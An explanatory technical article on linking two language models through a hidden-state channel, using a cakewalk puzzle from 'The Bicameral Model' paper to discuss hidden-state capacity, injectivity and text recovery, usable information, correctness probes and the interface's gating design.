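# Writing problem-specific code from another model's hidden states

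## The question and the background it needs

Language models usually exchange information as text that one model writes and another reads. Researchers have also connected models through a hidden-state channel, which feeds the numbers that one model computes internally into another model without converting them to text. One use of such a channel is to have a model write a program for a problem that only the other model has read.

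*The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, May 2026), a paper from the Agentic AI group at Amazon Web Services, reports a case in which one language model read a puzzle about a cakewalk and a second model, which received none of the puzzle's words, wrote a short Python program to solve it. In the puzzle, Tim walks around a circle of 11 numbered steps. He begins on step 1 and takes 139 steps in all, and the problem is to find where he stops. The program calculated `final_step = (1 + 139 - 1) % 11`, where the percent sign gives the remainder after division, and printed the correct answer, 7.

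The sender is the model that read the puzzle, and the receiver is the model that wrote the program (the paper calls them the primary and auxiliary models). Their only connection was the interface, a small trained network that carried the sender's internal numbers into the receiver.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Qwen3-4B, the four-billion-parameter model that served as both sender and receiver in the cakewalk case, the list has 2,560 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, which changes the numbers but not the length. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Flamant and colleagues write it as $h^{(\ell)}(t)$,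 where $t$ is the token's position and $\ell$ is the layer. Layer $\ell = 0$ is the lookup table's output, and the model makes its prediction from the hidden state at the top of the stack.

Much of the work inside a layer treats each token by itself. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From each token's hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

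$$a_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. After one more matrix multiplication, the layer adds the result to the hidden state. The sums stop at $t$ because a model that generates text has no later tokens to use. Because of attention, the hidden state at the word "circle" in Tim's puzzle can carry information about the number 11, which appears in an earlier sentence.

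In next-token generation, the model converts the top hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Reading works in nearly the same way, but the next token comes from the given text. So the model produces hidden states for both the question it reads and the answer it writes.

The software stores each layer's keys and values for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. If something changes a hidden state halfway up the stack, the layers above compute their keys and values from the changed state, the cache keeps them, and later tokens attend to them. In linked models, a signal that enters the receiver at one token therefore continues to affect later ones, as Flamant and colleagues point out.

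Two more terms concern training. A frozen model is one whose original weights stay fixed while something attached to it learns. An adapter is one such attachment, a small trained addition to a layer. The adapters in the Python experiment have this form:

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, W_{\text{up}}\, \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\, h)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the 2,560 numbers to $r = 64$, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result to full length, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. $W_{\text{up}}$ starts out as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Training in this experiment adjusted about 2.3 million parameters, while the roughly eight billion in the two copies of Qwen3-4B stayed frozen. Nearly two million of the trained parameters are in adapters, which are placed at three layers in each copy. Because of these adapters,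 the coupled sender's hidden states differ somewhat from those of the off-the-shelf model, even though its original weights are unchanged.

### What "without the problem text" means

Flamant and colleagues gave the receiver a prompt with instructions for its tool, in this case a sandbox that runs Python, but no information about the problem. After that, the receiver's input consisted of its own earlier tokens and its programs' printed output. The researchers also explored a version that copied the problem's tokens into the receiver's stream, but did not use it in any reported experiment.

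A run has three phases. First, the receiver reads its tool instructions with the connection switched off. Then the sender reads the problem. At every token, the interface takes the sender's hidden state at a chosen layer and mixes part of it into the receiver's hidden state at the same step. The receiver mostly writes filler tokens during this phase. In the last phase, both models generate one token each per step, with the connection still open.

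No problem token enters the receiver's input, but the receiver gets one vector for each token the sender reads or writes. Tim's puzzle is about forty tokens long and each vector has 2,560 numbers, so the receiver is offered roughly 100,000 numbers before the sender writes anything. A learned gate limits how much of each vector gets in, but traces of everything admitted stay in the receiver's key-value cache. The neural translation systems of 2014 had much less capacity because they compressed a whole sentence into a single fixed-size vector, and they lost detail when the sentence was long.

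The receiver gets the hidden states of the tokens the sender writes as well as those of the question. By the time the receiver starts its program, the sender may have restated the question, picked out the numbers and set up the calculation. Training encourages this order, because Flamant and colleagues used worked solutions in which each block of code follows the reasoning behind it. The receiver may therefore be working from both the question and a partial solution.

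The receiving model can still get the problem's content without seeing its text, because the sender's hidden states are produced from the problem's tokens by a fixed computation. How much of the wording someone could reconstruct from those states has to be measured.

### Four claims in one sentence

The paper's abstract states that the receiver can "generate problem-specific code from hidden-state signals alone". A reader could take any of four claims from that:

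1. The receiver's output depends on the problem that the sender read.
2. The program is correct.
3. The pair solves more problems than one model working alone.
4. The receiver does part of the reasoning.

Dependence is the weakest of these, and it is hard to doubt for the cakewalk, since nothing in a set of tool instructions would lead a model to the number 139. But dependence comes in degrees. If the receiver had picked up only that the problem involved remainders, it would have written a program with the remainder operator (%) and the wrong numbers, and that program would still have depended on the problem. The direct test is to replace the hidden states with those from another problem, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the program changes to match.

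A program can print the correct answer using a flawed method, as in Tim's case. The `+ 1` and `- 1` cancel, so the program just computes the remainder of 139 divided by 11. That works for 139, but for a walk of 143 steps the same formula would print 0, when Tim would be standing on step 11. A grader that compares only the printed number with the answer key will not detect this flaw.

People who test code-writing models have met this problem on a larger scale. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) inspected by hand programs that had passed every test in a benchmark, one for each of 50 problems. They found that 30% were wrong on HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, and 60% were wrong on APPS, a harder set. With many more tests per problem, the rate on their own data set fell from 62% to 4%. They also dropped any problem whose tests all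 had the same expected output, because a program that always prints "YES" could pass those tests without depending on the problem at all.

The pair beats a single model if its total score over the whole test set is higher. It can solve some problems that the single model gets wrong and still score lower overall, as happened in the Python experiment. A higher score would also be ambiguous, because the pair has a Python sandbox and some extra trained parameters, and either might raise the score even if very little information about the problem passes through the channel.

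The last of the four, the division of labour, is the hardest to establish. The sender may have already worked out the expression "139 modulo 11", so that the receiver only had to write it in Python syntax. Or the receiver may have got only two numbers and the idea of a circle, and worked out the operation itself. Both cases produce the same line of code, so counting correct answers cannot distinguish them. That requires finding out what the sender's hidden states contained when the receiver began to write.

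### Decoders that never read the source text

It is unsurprising that a model can write a program from vectors, because the original transformer already wrote text from them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with an encoder that reads the source, for example an English sentence, and a decoder that writes the output, for example its German translation. The decoder never receives the English words as input. It reaches the source only through cross-attention, an extra attention step in which the queries come from the decoder's hidden states and the keys and values come from the encoder's.

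The same design has produced programs for years. AlphaCode, which DeepMind built for programming contests, translated problem descriptions into code. The encoder processed the description, and the decoder wrote the program one token at a time. The largest version had 8 layers in the encoder and 56 in the decoder, so most of its layers were in the part that did not take the description as direct input. Li and colleagues report an average ranking in the top 54.3% of participants over ten simulated contests on the site Codeforces. That result also depended on filtering, which used the problem statement a second time: the system generated up to millions of programs per problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the statement. The review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes a replacement, AlphaCode 2, that uses Google's Gemini model.

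The CodeT5 models are a closer match to the cakewalk. *CodeT5* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a small encoder-decoder for code, and *CodeT5+* (Wang, Le and colleagues, 2023) followed it with a larger family. The later paper reports results for both on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the models had to answer with Python programs. Given 100 attempts per problem, the 220-million-parameter CodeT5 solved 58.4% and the 770-million-parameter CodeT5+ solved 73.8%. In both models, the decoder received each word problem only as vectors from the encoder, and it wrote programs containing that problem's numbers.

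An encoder and its decoder train together. Every mistake in the output leads to adjustments in the encoder as well, so its vectors become whatever the decoder needs, and neither half is much use for writing programs alone. The two copies of Qwen3-4B, by contrast, were each a complete working model before anyone connected them, and training had already shaped the sender's hidden states for its own next-token predictions. If a receiver can extract numbers and relations from those states, that is some evidence that the sender already held them in a usable form, which a jointly trained encoder cannot provide. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the sender had no adapters, because training could use them to reshape its hidden states to suit the receiver. The states are also easier for the receiver to use because both are copies of one model, so their vectors share a format from the start.

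Earlier work also joined pretrained models. For the CodeT5+ versions with two billion or more parameters, Wang and colleagues connected a separately pretrained encoder and decoder with one new cross-attention layer. They froze the decoder but kept training the encoder. Flamant and colleagues cite a closer precedent, the 2024 system CALM by Rachit Bansal and colleagues, which links two frozen models through cross-attention on their intermediate hidden states. They present the two-way exchange at every token, while both models are generating, as their own addition.

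## What a problem's hidden states contain

A hidden-state channel cannot deliver more information than the sender's hidden states contain. A short calculation gives a very loose upper limit on that amount.

### Raw capacity

At 16 bits per number, one hidden state in Qwen3-4B takes up 2,560 × 16 = 40,960 bits. Naming one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes at most $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, and *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gives the same figure. One state therefore has as many bits as about 2,400 tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the ratio at about 2,700 because it counts 15 bits per token.

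The forty or so tokens of Tim's cakewalk puzzle take up at most 700 bits, and a single hidden state can hold almost sixty times that. A program needs even less information than the full wording contains. The size of the circle, the starting step and the number of steps taken are all below 1,000, so together they fit in 30 bits, and a few more bits would specify the operation.

Raw capacity overstates content because many of those bits make no difference to anything. The last few bits of a number are often too small to affect the layers above, and many coordinates rise and fall together, so that one predicts another. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of software tools into vectors, gives a formula that allows for this:

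$$C = m \, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$$

Here $m$ is the number of vectors, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that carry independent information, and $B$ is the number of values that remain distinguishable in each. Suppose that only 200 of the 2,560 coordinates carry independent information and that each has 8 distinguishable values. The capacity of one state then falls from 40,960 bits to 600, or about 35 tokens. The 200 and the 8 are invented, but they show how much capacity depends on $d_{\text{eff}}$ and $B$, which cannot be determined from the width of the vector.

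*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much text a model can recover from one vector. The researchers put a single trainable vector in front of a frozen model's input and adjusted it until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, at 99% accuracy or better. The limit was 792 tokens for strings of random words, which the model cannot guess from context. The vector has 4,096 numbers, which in theory gives it room for about 3,860 tokens. Because the model would have predicted some tokens correctly without the vector, the researchers also counted only the additional correct ones. The vector added about 1,090 correct tokens for books and 620 for random words, or 28% and 16% of the theoretical limit.

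A frozen model can thus recover a long text from one vector. But gradient descent optimized these vectors separately for each text, and a model does not produce them when it processes text normally. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) studied ordinary hidden states, using 262,144 sentences and Llama 3.2-1B. It estimated their entropy, a measure of how much the states vary from text to text. At each layer the estimate rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, after more tokens in deeper layers than in shallow ones. The values depend on how well a trained compressor describes the states, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than its height. The shape suggests that a single token's state eventually stops accumulating detail, at least in a form this method detects.

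### Different inputs give different states

The plateau might seem to mean that late tokens lose the details of early ones. In a strict mathematical sense they almost never do. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different inputs almost surely give different hidden states at the last token:

$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

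In this formula, $r(s;\theta_T)$ is the top hidden state of the last token of input $s$, and $\theta_T$ are the model's weights after $T$ steps of training. A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output.

The theorem covers transformers that generate text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near any point. The activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU does not, because its graph has a corner at zero. The initial weights must be drawn from a distribution with a density, such as the normal distribution, and training must use a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of initial weights.

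For the proof, take two different inputs and treat the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The inputs collide wherever $h$ is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or zero only at isolated points. So it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two inputs, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the inputs differ in their last token, they let that token's embedding (its vector from the lookup table) pass through the network unchanged. If the inputs first differ earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the mismatch. Random initial weights therefore make the two inputs collide with probability zero.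 Because there are finitely many possible inputs, this holds for all pairs at once.

Training does not push the weights into the collision set, because a gradient step is itself a real-analytic map and is locally reversible outside a set with no volume. A gradient step can stretch and bend a region of weight space but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume.

The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers round. It cannot hold literally for states stored in 16-bit precision, because there are more possible inputs of 2,400 tokens than there are vectors of 2,560 16-bit numbers, so some inputs must share a last state. Those inputs may all be gibberish that nobody would type. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary texts also share last states.

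Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed text collection, and compared the last states of every pair, about five billion in all. Using a collision threshold of one millionth, they found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. They then searched where collisions were most likely, by taking the ten prompts with the closest states and appending every token in the vocabulary to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again found no collisions.

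Coarser rounding does cause collisions. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the stored last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per number and found none, but at 4 bits he found 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Inputs are certain to stay distinct if the rounding step $\delta$ satisfies

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest distance between any two of the states and $d$ is their length. The theorem guarantees only that $m$ is above zero. Rounding a model's weights is a different matter: Nikolaou and colleagues tested models with 4-bit weights and found no collisions. Coarse weights amount to a slightly different model, which can still compute finely graded states, whereas rounding the states wipes out small differences directly.

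The sender in the Python experiment does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because its adapters use ReLU and their $W_{\text{up}}$ matrices start at zero instead of at random values. An exact collision would still be surprising, but the current proof does not rule one out above the first adapter.

### Recovering the text

If each input has its own hidden states, then in principle someone can work back from the states to the input. Nikolaou and colleagues give a procedure called SIPIT for doing so. It requires the model's weights and the observed states of every position at one layer, and it recovers the text from left to right:

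1. Start with an empty text and the observed state of the first position.
2. Append a candidate token to the text recovered so far, and run the model up to the layer in question.
3. Compare the resulting state with the observed one. If they agree within a small tolerance, keep the token. If not, try another candidate.
4. Move to the next position and repeat until the text is complete.

The method works because the state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so once the earlier tokens are known, only one token remains unknown. With a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, recovering a text of $T$ tokens takes at most $T \times N$ trials. Tim's puzzle is 40 tokens long, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 it takes at most six million trials, while checking every possible text of that length would take 150,000⁴⁰.

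In practice SIPIT needs far fewer trials, because it uses gradients to decide which candidates to test first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also succeeded but took over an hour. SIPIT still works when the observed states contain some noise, as long as the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered all 50 ten-token prompts and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

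Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant on GPT-2 Small. For each position they start with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's state matches the observed one. Only then do they look up the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest and test those in turn. (SIPIT's published code goes back to a real token after every adjustment.) Their success rate depended on how long they searched and how many neighbours they were prepared to test:

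| Adjustment steps per token | Candidates tested, at most | Source of the ten-token prompts | Recovered without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10.0% |
| 600 | 100 | Web pages | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Web pages | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | Web pages | 97.5% |

SIPIT recovered all 100 web prompts that Słowikowski and Majewski used to compare the methods. It took 0.65 seconds per token, while their two longer searches took 17.8 and 30.6 seconds. The failures in the table therefore come from the search, not from missing information in the states.

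Most errors were on the most common words and punctuation marks, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a slight inaccuracy can make the search pick a neighbouring token. Names, technical terms and digits are more isolated, and the search seldom got them wrong. This is useful for writing programs, because the numbers in a problem, such as the 11 and the 139 in Tim's puzzle, should be among the easiest tokens to recover.

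Those experiments used short prompts, but Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token-matching score (F1) of 86.88 out of 100. Depth makes recovery harder because the gradients pass back through many layers, where they can explode, and because the search tends to settle on a wrong solution. Dong and colleagues reduced the problem by writing each unknown embedding as a combination of basis vectors of the embedding space, which leaves fewer quantities to adjust.

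They also recovered text without using the weights. They collected hidden states for texts of their own and trained an encoder-decoder model to translate the states back into text. It scored 81.6 on prompts of about a thousand tokens. This result is the most relevant to a receiver, which also has to learn from examples how to read another model's states and cannot test guesses by running the sender. With either method, stored or transmitted hidden states can expose private text.

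Needing a state at every position is less of a problem for linked models, since the interface takes one state from the sender for every token. Under the theorem, the last state alone still corresponds to a unique input, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding that input efficiently to future work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a trained decoder that recovers a prompt's meaning, though not its exact wording, from a single state of 2,048 numbers.

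### Information that is present and information a reader can use

SIPIT may run the sender thousands of times to find one token. The receiver gets each vector once and can do only a fixed amount of computation on it, so the states can contain a fact that the receiver can't extract. Information theory has separate measures for the information that is present and the information that a receiver with limited computation can extract.

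The standard measure, due to Claude Shannon, is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, the average number of bits it takes to name its value, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the number still needed by someone who has $X$. Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Let $X$ be the text of a problem and $t(X)$ the hidden states that the sender computes from it. The states can contain no more information about anything than the text does, and if $t$ is injective, they contain exactly as much. By this measure, a model adds no information when it works on a puzzle. The text of the cakewalk puzzle already determines that Tim stops on step 7, and so does the output of the lookup table, before the first layer runs.

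Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of the prediction rules that the reader is able to apply, and define

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

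$f[x](y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ assigns to the value $y$ when the reader sees $x$, and $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees nothing. $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average error achievable with any of the reader's rules, measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. The usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, often called V-information, is how much seeing $X$ lowers that error. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ equals Shannon's mutual information.

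A cakewalk with two steps, numbered 0 and 1, shows the difference. Tim starts on step $a$ and moves $b$ places, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. He stops on step $Y = (a+b) \bmod 2$, so $Y$ is 0 if $a$ and $b$ are equal and 1 if they differ. Anyone who has $a$ and $b$ can work out $Y$, and the mutual information between $(a,b)$ and $Y$ is 1 bit.

Suppose the reader is a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ is high when they differ and low when they match, so the reader does best by giving both outcomes a probability of one half, and the usable information is 0 bits. If an earlier layer also computes a third number, $c = a + b - 2ab$, which always equals $Y$, the same kind of reader can give the correct outcome a probability as close to one as desired. The usable information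 is then 1 bit, while Shannon's measure is 1 bit with or without $c$.

Computation can therefore create usable information, but never Shannon information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its plain text contain the same Shannon information when the public key is known, but almost any reader gets more from the plain text. A reader may also need a longer message than the minimum that could encode the facts. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* calculates that the facts in its benchmark fit into 110 to 281 bits, or 7 to 17 tokens, but the plain-language notes that its reader could decode reliably took about twenty tokens per fact.

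*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to the internal vectors of neural networks. It includes a conditional version, which measures how much a reader gains from one source when it already has another. This makes it possible to define precisely whether hidden states hold more than the text. They hold more usable information whenever the sender has done work on the problem that the reader could not have done itself, although they never hold more information in Shannon's sense.

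For linked models, $\mathcal{V}$ is whatever the receiver and its interface can learn to compute. Two receivers may get different amounts of information from the same states, and a number that one receiver fails to use may still be in the states.

### Signs of the answer before the model writes it

Researchers usually test for usable information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a hidden state. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (June 2026), Di Cicco used one to predict, before a model had written any code, whether the code would be correct.

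The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, the same size as the sender's in the cakewalk case. It attempted 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with tests, and passed 178 on the first try. Di Cicco took the hidden state of the last prompt token from the upper layers, reduced it to its main directions of variation, and fitted a logistic regression to predict pass or fail. He repeated this on 50 random splits of the tasks, each time using 80% to choose the layer and fit the regression, and the rest to test it.

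The probe's AUC was 0.881. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen passed task above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, so it could explain part of the probe's result. Di Cicco therefore removed the part of each of the 2,560 numbers that a linear function of prompt length could predict, and the probe still scored 0.842.

So after the model reads a task, its state contains information that can be used to predict how the attempt will go. It is less clear what that information is. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco controlled only for length. A probe could score well by detecting difficulty or a familiar type of problem, even if the state contained no information about the program the model would write. The result also comes from a single model.

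Research on existing code suggests the same caution. *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states for correct and incorrect programs in four models and extracted the direction in which they differ most. Scoring new programs along that direction identified the correct one more often than using the model's probabilities or stated confidence. The best accuracies for picking the one correct program out of four ranged from 41% to 63%, compared with 25% for guessing.

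In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (August 2026), Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested 576 ways of extracting this signal. None was best throughout, because the most effective prompt, token position and model differed between the two benchmarks. They also built pairs of programs that differed only in the fault, to remove distractions such as style and variable names, but this did not help. On one benchmark, a direction fitted to such pairs separated them accurately but did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs. These directions do not seem to pick up a single, general marker of correctness.

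Both lines of work predict a verdict on a program, but a receiver needs the content. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closer to finding content in *From Brewing into Resolution*. They gave models short Python programs, each with a one-digit result, and followed the correct digit through the layers with two tests. The first uses a linear probe at each layer to test whether the digit is available, meaning that an outside classifier can extract it. The second moves the hidden state of the last prompt token into another run of the same model, where the prompt contains the question but not the code, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If they produce the right digit, the state is ready, meaning that the model itself can use it.

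The digit usually became available well before it was ready. The average gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 10.7 layers, about 38% of the model's depth, and across 16 models it ranged from 24% to 42%. These averages cover only the cases in which both tests succeeded at some layer. A probe will sometimes pick the right digit by chance, since there are only ten, and this would make the gap look longer than it is. But the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required correct results at two or three layers in a row.

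They also compared programs containing a loop with equivalent programs that spelled out every step. The answer became available at about the same depth in both, and the two forms diverged only between availability and readiness.

The second test is itself a small hidden-state channel, because transferring one vector lets a run that never receives the code produce the code's result. The transfer works only from a certain depth onwards, so the layer an interface reads from could determine whether the receiver can use the state without converting it. Unlike a plain transfer, a trained interface can learn, as a probe does, to convert a state that is available but not yet ready. The exact depths may not carry over to the cakewalk, where the sender read a word problem and the receiver had to produce an expression rather than a digit.

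## How hidden states are passed into the second model

The receiver can use a fact in the sender's hidden states only if it arrives in a form that the receiver's layers can process. In Flamant and colleagues' system, the interface is meant to convert the hidden states into such a form at every token. It also carries a signal back to the sender, because the sender needs the result of the program that the receiver runs.

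### One generation step

During a step, each model processes one token of its own text:

1. Both models run from the lookup table up to the layer where the forward connection sits.
2. The interface takes the sender's hidden state at that point, translates it and mixes it into the receiver's hidden state.
3. Both models continue through their middle layers to the return connection.
4. The interface takes the receiver's hidden state and mixes it into the sender's in the same way.
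5. Both models run their remaining layers, and each produces a token.

The mixing rule in step 2 is

$$h_a \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,h_a + \sigma\, f(h_p), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sigmoid}(g(h_a))$$

Here $h_p$ is the sender's state and $h_a$ is the receiver's (the subscripts stand for primary and auxiliary). The translation network $f$ converts the sender's state into the receiver's format. The gate applies the sigmoid function to the output of a small network $g$, giving values between 0 and 1. Step 4 uses the same rule with the roles swapped and its own $f$ and $g$.

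Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, with $h_a = (2, -1)$, $f(h_p) = (6, 3)$ and $g(h_a) = -1.1$. The sigmoid gives $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{1.1}) \approx 0.25$, so the receiver's new state is

$$0.75 \times (2, -1) + 0.25 \times (6, 3) = (3, 0)$$

With $\sigma = 0$ the receiver would have kept its own state, $(2, -1)$, and $\sigma = 1$ would have replaced it entirely with $(6, 3)$. Some versions of the interface compute a separate $\sigma$ for each coordinate, but the Python pair used one $\sigma$ per token.

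Because $\sigma$ is computed from the receiver's state below the point where the sender's signal enters, it depends directly only on the receiver's own tokens. The gate can therefore open where a number belongs in a half-written program, but it cannot react directly to the sender reading a number. The problem can influence $\sigma$ only by changing which tokens the receiver writes. The signal that passes through the gate still depends on the sender at every token, because $\sigma$ multiplies $f(h_p)$. In preliminary experiments, Flamant and colleagues also computed the gate from the sender's state or left it out altogether, and the pairs still learned to communicate.

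### Why the signal stays available

Whatever the interface mixes in at a token changes that token's entries in the receiver's key-value cache, in the layers above the mixing point. Once the sender has read Tim's puzzle, each of these layers has about forty altered entries, one for each token of the problem, at positions where the receiver itself mostly wrote filler. The receiver can attend to any of these entries while it writes the program, so it can look up 139 when the program needs that number instead of holding the whole puzzle in its latest state.

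The caches below the mixing point contain only information from the tool instructions, filler, code and printed output, so the receiver processes the sender's signal only in its upper layers. Once the receiver has written a number such as 139 into the program, that number is an ordinary token in its text, and the lower layers can process it too.

In one prototype, which Flamant and colleagues tested on arithmetic, the receiver can write a calculator expression using the cache, without a live connection to the sender. The connection switches off in both directions as soon as the receiver starts a calculator call, and the sender waits until the connection resumes at the last token of the calculator's result. The numbers in the expression must therefore come from signals that the receiver admitted before the call. Five interfaces trained first on the normal schedule and then on this one still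 averaged 93.3% on a test of integer problems.

### Twin models and the identity interface

Flamant and colleagues used two kinds of translation. In the learned version, $f$ is a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units. For a pair of Qwen2.5-0.5B models, whose hidden states have 896 numbers, the two translation networks contain about 99% of the interface's 15.9 million trained parameters. In the identity version, $f(h_p) = h_p$, so the sender's state goes into the mixture unconverted. This requires both models' hidden states to have the same length and format, as they do in two copies of one model.

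The Python experiment used the identity version. With twin models and a fully open gate, the rule becomes $h_a \leftarrow h_p$, and the receiver's upper layers start from an exact copy of the sender's state. If the gate stayed fully open while the sender read the puzzle, those layers would compute nearly the same thing as the sender's own upper layers, except that the receiver can also attend to its tool instructions, each copy has its own adapters, and the return signal changes the sender. The pair would act much like a single Qwen3-4B that reads instructions for using Python and then a word problem, with the sender's lower layers doing the reading and the receiver's upper layers doing the writing. That makes the correct numbers in the cakewalk program much less surprising.

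A fully open gate would not work for writing code. If the receiver's state were a copy of the sender's at every step, the receiver would tend to continue the sender's sentence instead of its own program. The receiver therefore has to keep some of its own state, so its upper layers must process a blend of hidden states for two tokens from different texts. The original model was not trained on such blends.

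Other experiments show that closely related models can use each other's states without conversion. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, tested this with two copies of a Llama model and no training at all. One copy read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the other had to say which country Alice was in. The researchers took the sender's hidden state for the last token after layer 26 and put it in place of the receiver's last state at the same depth. They did this once, before the receiver began its answer:

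| What the second copy received | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% |
| The sum of both states | 34% | 71% |
| The average of both states | 36% | 70% |
| The first copy's state as a replacement | 78% | 83% |
| A text message from the first copy | 69% | 77% |
| The first copy's full text | 84% | 86% |

A single unconverted vector recovered most of what the full text would have provided. Blending worked worse than replacement, especially in the smaller model. Ramesh and Li suggest that a replacement is certain to be the kind of vector the receiver normally handles, while a sum or an average may not be. The receiver also loses little information through replacement here, because its question is still in the cache from the earlier tokens.

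The two models do not need identical weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its fine-tuned version, and vice versa, without converting the hidden states passed between them. When the first 8 of 32 layers came from the base model Apertus and the rest from the fine-tuned version, the combined model did at least as well as the base model on a test of judging authorship. When the first 8 layers came from the fine-tuned version instead, the base model's ability on this test disappeared, although the other 24 layers were its own. The lower layers determined what information the upper layers received. *Representational Inertia* (2026) ran two versions of a model on the same input and replaced one's hidden state with the other's, which could reverse behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced.

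In the Flamant system, however, the identity version depends heavily on its adapters. The following scores are for one-step arithmetic problems with numbers up to 100 million, which the sender reads and the receiver can solve with a calculator:

| Interface between two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B | Trained parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Learned translation, no adapters | 15.9 million | 95.7% (mean of five runs) |
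| Identity, one gate value per coordinate, adapters | 919,000 | 84.2% |
| Identity, one gate value per token, adapters | 803,000 | 68.1% (mean of five runs) |
| Identity, one gate value per token, no adapters | 115,000 | 39.0% |
| Sender alone | none | about 37% |

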